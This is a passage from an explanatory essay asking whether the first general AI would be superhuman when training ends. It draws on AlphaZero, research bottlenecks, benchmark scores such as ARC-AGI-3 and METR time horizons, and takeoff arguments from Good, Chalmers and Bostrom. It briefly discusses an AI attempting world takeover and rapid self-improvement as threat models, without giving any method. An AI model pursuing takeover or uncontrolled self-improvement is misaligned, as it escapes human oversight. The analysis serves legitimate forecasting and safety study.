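
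Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). They trained a separate network for each game, with almost identical settings, and compared each one with a leading program.

| Program and game | Length of run | Games of self-play | Rival | Time to overtake the rival |
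|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | under 2 hours |

In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none. At shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew two and lost eight.

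AlphaZero learned in hours partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. It had 5,000 chips to play its training games and another 64 to adjust the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games.

AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person does. It had played nearly 20 million games of chess when it overtook Stockfish, assuming it played at a constant rate throughout its training. Somebody who played ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero learned chess in less time than any human, but it learned much less from each game.

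AlphaGo Zero also didn't learn things in the order humans do. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, long sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, when it was already good at much subtler things. If a general AI learned in an equally strange order, its teachers could not assume it had mastered the easy lessons just because it had mastered the hard ones.

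### Why a game is an ideal school

The rules gave both programs a perfect simulator, so the programs could compute exactly what position each move would lead to and who had won at the end, without needing human input or waiting for real-world results. They also always had an opponent of the right strength, because they played against themselves.

AlphaGo Zero kept using this simulator after training, and much of its strength came from trying out moves in this exact copy of the game before choosing one. Without search, its larger network had a rating of 3,055 points, slightly below the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, its rating was 5,185. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a gap of just 200 means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

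Few other subjects offer anything as good. Formal mathematics comes close, because a computer can check every step of a proof without waiting for results from the physical world, though the check doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting. In programming, a machine can run its code and find out within seconds whether it passes a test, but a program that passes may still not be what the customer wanted. Sotala adds software security, where an attacker can practise on a copy of the software.

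Engineers also build simulators for cars, robots and aircraft, but these are approximations, and a learner can come to rely on their mistakes. Even small differences in timing made Keen's Atari player worse when its makers moved it to a second robot. Nobody has a reliable simulator of a company, a marriage or an election. A system could practice millions of job interviews against its own model of people, but if the model is wrong, its improvement may not carry over to interviews with real people.

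### Can records replace experience?

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks very fast growth is unlikely. Sotala reports his argument that an AI needs knowledge as well as computing power, and that gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time.

Sotala replies that a learner can get feedback from records. Chess students spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover up the next move, guess what the grandmaster played, and then look. A machine could do the same with forum arguments, emails and videos, predicting what each person will say next and then checking. It would have to find, download and process the material, but it wouldn't have to wait for the conversations to happen. Unlike a person, it could also study many records at once. Sotala concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow an AI down very much, though he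 accepts that subjects such as physics would probably require new experiments.

Language models have since provided a good deal of evidence for this reply, because pretraining works in much the same way and teaches them a lot about people they have never interacted with.

But records show only what happened after the decisions people made, so reading more of them cannot show what would have happened after different ones. Parole files record how released prisoners behaved, but not how those who stayed in jail would have behaved, which a parole board needs to know before it changes its policy. A doctor's records have the same problem if the sickest patients got the strongest drug. A learner can sometimes correct for this by careful reasoning, but often somebody has to try the other option.

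Go provides a small test of how far a system can get by learning from human records. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. At first it played better than the version that learned by playing itself, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. In a field without a simulator, a new AI could still get a quick start from human records, but the practice it needed to improve further might take years.

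### Learning by copying others

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI and human culture, makes a stronger case for the slow view. It draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people owe their achievements mostly to culture. According to the essay, individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, but they do better because they constantly imitate each other, so useful discoveries survive the people who made them. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals, skills the Inuit had learned over many generations. The Romans were as clever as we are, but for centuries none of them thought of a number system with a zero.

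On this view, imitation is fast but takes a learner only as far as others have already gone. Further progress requires trying new things, most of which fail. The essay accepts that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days, but attributes this to the unlimited data that self-play provides. It argues that an AI planning something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would have no such data and so would "with overwhelming likelihood fail" before it succeeded.

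The claim about chimpanzees is hard to accept as it stands. If people are so much better at absorbing what others know, their brains differ in a way that matters a great deal for learning. People also do more than imitate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although nobody had shown them a grammatical language to copy. Imitation does not easily explain this, though it took a community of children rather than one child alone.

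The argument about trial and error still holds despite these objections, but it applies differently to a new AI than to the explorers. The explorers failed because they lacked local knowledge, whereas an AI trained on the world's writing would start with much of what every literate culture has recorded. It would need trial and error only to learn what people hadn't discovered or hadn't written down. According to the essay, culture advances because many people try different things and others copy the few successes. Thousands of copies of an AI could do this too, and share a success within minutes, though identical copies would tend to have the same ideas.

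### Waiting for experiments

A research paper from 2026 turns the point about trial and error into a model. Luuk, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher working through a pool of hypotheses. Some would lead to progress and the rest are dead ends. The researcher's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the pool is productive, the chance that a given test succeeds is

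β + (1 − β) × *r*

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The formula then gives the average number of tests each needs for one success.

| Productive share of hypotheses | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 1.10 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 1.11 | 8.3 times |

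The speed-up never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare good hypotheses are. It grows only because the ordinary researcher gets slower, while the superintelligent one needs about one test per success throughout.

This leads to what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Greater intelligence adds little if good ideas are easy to find and a lot if they are hard to find, but even then somebody still has to carry out the tests that succeed, and in the physical world these take time. Suppose a technology requires 100 discoveries, one after another, and each test takes a month. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, the ordinary researcher needs about 76 years and the superintelligent one a little over nine, which is a huge improvement but not a takeoff in days.

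Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries depended on others and the amount of noise varied between problems. With no dead ends added, the superintelligent researcher was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When three-quarters of the hypotheses were dead ends, it was 7.5 times as fast, because the ordinary researcher took much longer while its own time rose only from 12 steps to 13. Making each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, made the work take about 95 times as long even for a researcher who always chose correctly. Compulsory delays for permission cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage in a digital field from 8.6 times to 2.8.

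Much of the model's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The limit of nine comes from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. When Luuk compared the superintelligent researcher with a much weaker one, the limit was 100 times and the simulated speed-up reached 55. In the model, intelligence also affects only which hypothesis to test next, but a good scientist designs experiments that decide between many hypotheses at once. Finding the one correct explanation among 1,000 takes about 500 tests on average if you test them one by one, but ten if each test rules out half of those remaining. A superintelligence might find ways to design such tests where people can't. It might also run many experiments at the same time, whereas the researcher in the model chooses one hypothesis at each step.

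Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems and that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. On reasoning, he points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. He also makes an exception for purely digital fields, where tests can run at computer speed. But Luuk and Kelly both argue that even the cleverest investigator has to wait for an experiment to finish, and that point does not depend on the simulation's details.

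The delay would mostly affect discoveries that nobody has made yet. Luuk counts everything an AI can read without special permission as knowledge it already has. To match today's chemists, a system would mainly need what they already know, and much of that is in print. An AI might therefore catch up with people quickly in chemistry and then move ahead much more slowly, because it would have to wait for experiments. In mathematics, it might do both at the same speed.

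### A child's words and a model's

The ability to learn from little data matters most when data is scarce, and people are still far better at it than language models. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta pretrained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

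The comparison is a little unfair to the model. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with whatever evolution has built in. The model learns many languages, several programming languages and a large part of an encyclopaedia, and no 13-year-old knows all of that. Nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain if both learned the same things from the same evidence.

Researchers have tried to narrow the data gap between children and language models through the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. In the first round, in 2023, the winning entries did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. These tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, so they show that a model can learn the structure of a language from about as many words as a child encounters, but not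 that it can learn everything else a teenager knows. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, which suggests that computing power can make up for some missing data, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. The 2024 competition also let entrants train on pictures as well as text, but none of them beat the organisers' baseline models in that category, so adding pictures has not been enough to reproduce whatever helps children learn.

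A system that learns little from each example can still learn quickly. A large developer can train it on trillions of tokens in a few months by running thousands of chips at once. Poor sample efficiency is a much greater handicap for a task with only fifty examples, such as treating a rare disease or adapting to a particular employer's habits.

Byrnes guesses that a system could go from random weights to the level of a human adult in a couple of weeks. No experiment supports this yet, because nobody has found the algorithm such a system would use. He reasons that nobody would accept a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could make it much shorter.

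The system would also need a source of experience, and to fit 20 years of it into two weeks, it would have to learn about 520 times as fast as a person. It could read, watch recordings or practise in a simulator at that speed, but it couldn't speed up its dealings with people or objects. Developers could run 520 copies for two weeks each and combine what they learned. The copies would have 20 years of experience between them, but none would have seen how anything turned out after a month. Two weeks therefore seems more plausible for learning to do mathematics or programming than for learning to manage people, even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm.

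### Learning on the job

A new system could make up for gaps in its training if it kept learning after release. Today's language models can use examples and notes without changing their weights, but more lasting learning is hampered by catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it had learned when it learns something new.

AlphaGo Zero learned for 40 days without that problem, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. It constantly produced new games, and each adjustment to its network drew on positions from the most recent 500,000. A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games between them. An AI that works in an office has no comparable test of whether what it learns today has made it worse at something it learned last year.

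Language models can forget a great deal when developers teach them something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions that it had been able to answer. After ordinary training on the new facts, its score fell by 89 percent. They also trained a model with a large bank of memory slots, changing only the slots that it used much more for the new facts than for older text. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11 percent. But a system that lost 11 percent of its remaining score with every batch of lessons would lose about half of its original score after six batches.

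This experiment tested whether a model could retain facts, which is easier than getting better at a job. The evidence on agents that learn skills from their own experience, such as Keen's robot, still comes mostly from games.

If Oak Lab or another developer builds agents that never stop learning, it will be harder to establish what a new system can do. Byrnes warns that an AI of this kind might fail to understand something when its developers test it, then work it out later. A test at release would measure only what the system had learned so far, so its developers would have to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning.

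## How capable have AI systems been when their training ends?

Developers usually stop training today's models before release, so researchers can measure what a model can do when its training ends. If general AI tends to start out superhuman, the most general systems so far may already show signs of it. Their strengths and weaknesses at release are evidence, and so is the speed of past progress. If AI has usually moved quickly from the level of a weak human to that of the best human, a new general system could easily skip the human level.

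### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a "do" definition. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and divides human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, so a system with 100 points would be a general AI. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

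| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that fits a list of conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
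| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | List uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, much like Drexler's amnesiac expert. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, while three abilities didn't improve. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had graded only these two models on their website, so later models may have a different profile.

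The scale stops at the human level. A model that passes every mathematics test gets ten points whether it is as good as an educated adult or better than any mathematician, so we cannot tell from the total whether a system is superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues think that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks.

People can work around some of the gaps. They can paste a whole computer program into a conversation because the model won't remember it from the day before, or connect the model to a search engine so it invents fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. That seems a little harsh, since a forgetful person can do more with a good notebook than without one.

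Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points, because a total lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The generalized mean equals the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and gives weak abilities more weight as *p* gets smaller. A system that scores 90 at one ability and 10 at another averages 50 when *p* is 1, 30 when *p* approaches 0, and 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the generalized mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, compared with 58 and 27 percent by his ordinary average.

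Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its score of zero for storing memories. A single zero would make the average zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 an average of 16 percent at *p* = 0. Replacing it with 1 percent would have given about 39 percent. The new measure shows how uneven GPT-5 is, but its exact value depends heavily on the number that replaces the zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total can hide a serious weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

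The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters as much as the choice of average. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. He describes a Google DeepMind scale that compares AI with skilled people. A "competent" AGI outperforms half of them, an "expert" AGI outperforms 90 percent, and a superintelligent AI outperforms them all. On this scale, a model that matched an educated adult at everything could still fall short of "competent".

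### Good engineers, poor researchers

Newer models are stronger in their best subjects but still have surprising weaknesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. But the same model did badly at simple puzzle games and failed at a research project.

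The research project was part of an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could use the internet but could not look up the findings. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

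Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A separate copy of the model reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, although they needed to start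 again. The reviews do not prove that the model could recognise good research, because it might have rejected any paper.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. These failures are compatible with the model's success in mathematics, where a conjecture is stated precisely and a proof either works or doesn't. A researcher has to decide what to test and how much evidence is enough.

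The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. The test also sets a much higher standard than matching Hendrycks's educated adult, who could not write a NeurIPS paper in six days either. So these models could be better than most people at AI research and still be much worse than professional researchers. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models.

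### One model with two scores

The puzzle games that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at belong to ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's ARC benchmarks. Each game is played on a flat grid without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

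eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the scoring squares a model's efficiency. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. A model gets no extra credit for beating the baseline. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1 percent.

In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

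OpenAI had explained in July why this software matters so much. A model like GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action. The standard software discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning.

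| Model | Games | Standard software | With the model's reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by OpenAI | Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by ARC Prize | Semi-private set | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The figures for Astra in the table come from runs with the most reasoning. Its 99.9 percent came from a run with slightly less. The two models played different sets of games, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the gap between them is too large for the software alone to explain. Both training and the software made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory management even without extended reasoning. It also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that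 software.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about the fairest test conditions. ARC Prize uses plain software that treats every company's model alike, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that customers use. Both tests are useful, but Astra's weights were the same in both, so neither result is the one true level of the model's capability.

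A model does not have a single level of capability at the end of training. A test shows that a model can do at least this well, but a developer who tests it at release cannot rule out that someone will get much better results from it a month later. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the project's software, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. This result has not been independently confirmed, but if it is right, the official test missed most of what the model could do.

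Engineers could also raise a score by building strategies for these particular games into the software, as Deep Blue's makers did with chess. This is only a weak objection to Astra's result, because the settings OpenAI changed are general ones that it also uses in its products. Astra wrote its own tools when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols.

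When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This makes it better than a typical member of the public who finished the level, but it doesn't show that Astra is superhuman at these games, because ARC Prize did not compare it with the best players. OpenAI estimates that the average person scores 48 percent, which is what somebody would get by taking 44 percent more actions than the baseline on every level.

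ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns something new, so it comes closer than most benchmarks to testing learning ability. But Astra's weights don't change while it plays, and it retains what it learns only as long as the software stores it. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's score does not make it an AGI.

### Decades in the human range

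AI Impacts (2020) collected estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range at five tasks.

| Task | Lower human level | Upper human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best player | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than the best player, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than the best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
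| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner, 1998 | Leading professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, about 2012 | Trained person, about 2015 | 3 years |

Chess programs reached the level of human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, but then took half a century to go from a rating of about 800 to above the human record of 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In draughts, programs achieved perfect play in 2007, only 13 years after they passed the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). No further improvement was possible against a perfect opponent, so the best human player had been quite close to the limit.

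These dates are approximate. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which did not play in human tournaments. At the top of the human range, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but three games are too few to show which was stronger. Grace therefore considers a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version and so should have won more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version would have won more than 11 percent. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers have tested some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to say when those programs passed the average person.

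In image recognition, the comparison between AI and people depends even more on the choice of human standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a large collection of labelled photographs and counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses matches the label. Many of the labels are specific categories such as dog breeds, and most people can recognise a dog without knowing its breed. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that accepted several labels for each picture and separated living things from objects. On objects, the median person was right 99 percent of the time and the best model 95 percent. So AI crossed the human performance range in three years only if human-level vision includes knowing the breeds.

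### Why a narrow range might take so long to cross

Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is tiny, because Einstein's brain was nearly the same as anyone else's, while the brains of mice and chimpanzees are very different. An AI that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore need only a day to get from an average person to Einstein. The blogger Scott Alexander found this convincing until he saw Katja Grace's evidence that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the worst human players to the best. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tries to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with this evidence.

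Grace suggests that people differ because each carries some harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this is little evidence of how hard it would be to design a better one. Two brains with almost the same design could therefore perform very differently. Alexander accepts this explanation of why people differ but thinks it leaves the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

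The brain may be badly suited to chess. If beginners can use hardly any of its power for the game, the worst human players are almost as bad as a player can be, and a program has to cross nearly the whole scale of ability to get from their level to the champion's. Driving does not fit this explanation. Evolution did prepare people for the vision and movement that driving requires, yet when Alexander was writing, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

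The cars reacted faster than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice and stray animals, so their average performance was somewhere in the human range. Alexander found it strange that such averages so often fall in the human range. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning. This is a good answer, and it is also a reason not to draw much from AI Impacts' list, which leaves out tasks such as long multiplication that machines mastered almost at once.

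Alexander lastly suggests that the human range is wide after all. He imagines an IQ scale for all animals, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a very dull person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and kept gaining four points a year, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, including more than 37 years between the dull person and Einstein. Such slow progress through the human range fits the history of chess, but Alexander invented the numbers, and his best evidence for them is a rough comparison of brain sizes, which he does not trust much.

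Another reader offered an explanation based on how the programs work rather than on people. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves up to some depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much computation. If computers double in speed every two years, that extra move takes about ten years of progress. Real programs skipped many bad lines and improved faster than this, but exponential growth in hardware still brought only slow gains in play. Strong human players instead recognise which moves are worth considering. AlphaGo learned to do something similar, and Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating a world champion within months.

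Crossing times may therefore depend mostly on the method, so the fifty-year crossing in chess may be a poor guide to general AI. They also apply only to the first crossing. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. A new chess program can be superhuman the first time it runs because its developer doesn't have to repeat the earlier research.

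### Many models or one training run

AI Impacts' figures combine decades of work by many teams, each starting with better methods and faster machines than the last. They do not measure how quickly a single system improves during training. AlphaGo Zero, for example, passed through most of the range of professional skill in only about a day.

A single new system can also jump well ahead of its rivals. In the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent, while the other teams still mislabelled more than a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless concludes that this improvement would have taken less than ten years at the earlier rate of progress.

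The fastest recent rise has been in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 percent fourteen months later. OpenAI reports 98 percent for Astra. Between the two dates, Epoch corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the 2025 and 2026 scores come from slightly different tests.

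These scores are the percentage of problems solved, and they include no human score for comparison. They may also make progress look more abrupt than it was. If all the problems are about equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them will solve almost none, and a slightly stronger one will solve almost all. The rise from 5 to 98 percent shows that AI got past this level of difficulty in little more than a year, but it doesn't show how much of the range of human mathematicians' ability AI crossed in that time.

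METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with no maximum score. It measures how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half of the tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

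The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, as Akimov (2026) recorded in *AGI Progress Journal* in February. A month later, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

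A time horizon also doesn't compare a model's skill with a person's, though it is easy to misread that way, and no particular horizon marks where models become superhuman. A model with a horizon of 14 hours fails half the tasks that take a skilled person that long, but it may finish the others much faster than the person would.

All of these series follow a succession of different models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, five models in turn took the lead, none by more than 3.2 points, which is about Epoch's margin of error for a single model. If general AI arrives through a series like this one, the first model that qualifies will probably be only slightly better overall than its predecessor, and earlier models will already have had most of its superhuman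 skills.

But an index of many tests can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump. With the same standard software, ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra within a few months. So one release can take AI from well below the average person to above them at a particular task, with no model in between to study.

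## How much do takeoff arguments depend on starting capability?

In most takeoff arguments, an AI of some stated ability is soon followed by a far better one. The starting point matters, though most of the debate is about how fast the improvement would be. People still have to do most of the work of improving a new system if it is below human level when its training ends. If it is well above human level by then, part of the takeoff has already happened.

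### Good and Chalmers

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once somebody designed a machine good enough to design better ones, but he did not say how good that machine would have to be. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he started instead with a machine that already surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

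The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine people have built is no better than the best machine people can build. If it is better at design than people are, it can build something better than their best, and so better than itself. This follows only if the machine is better at design than whoever built it. Good compares his machine with individuals, but a company's whole research staff builds a modern AI, with the help of a lot of software. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might not outdo the whole staff. Running many copies might make up the difference, but then the argument depends on hardware as well as on the machine's ability.

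We can't use Good's argument to determine whether the first general AI would be superhuman, because he assumes a superhuman machine and asks what it would do next. Chalmers starts lower, with an AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He argues that this would lead to an AI more intelligent than any human, and then to one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

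Chalmers's argument that AI would go from average to superhuman relies on an "extendible method", a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into software may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the algorithm or continue the training. Chalmers says the superhuman system would arrive "soon after" the human-level one, but he defines that as within decades, so an AI could stay near human level for twenty years without contradicting him.

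His last step requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests this might fail if a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a gain of only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains kept halving, the series would never end, but the total improvement would only be about 21 percent. A series that started at human level would stop slightly above it, and one that started at five times human level would stop at about six times. If returns diminish this quickly, the starting capability therefore determines how capable the system can become.

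Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky put more briefly in a 1996 article. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs take over this work, running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years. If the AIs started at ten times human speed, the whole series would take less than five months. At a tenth of human speed, it would take forty years, unless people did the work instead. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, and Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete.

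Chalmers adds that a system far below human level overall could start this kind of growth if it was good enough at one self-amplifying skill, such as programming. He doubts that this is likely, since humans are the clearest example of a system that can create something more intelligent than itself. But the possibility means that the starting ability that matters most is skill at AI research, which could be far above or below a system's other abilities.

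### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance can rise as developers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them. Bostrom also defines a crossover, the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

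He warns against assuming that getting from human level to superhuman must be harder than reaching human level. If one missing insight delays human-level AI for years, the first system with that insight might jump from below human level to far above it. The first general AI would then be superhuman when its training ended. Byrnes expects something similar.

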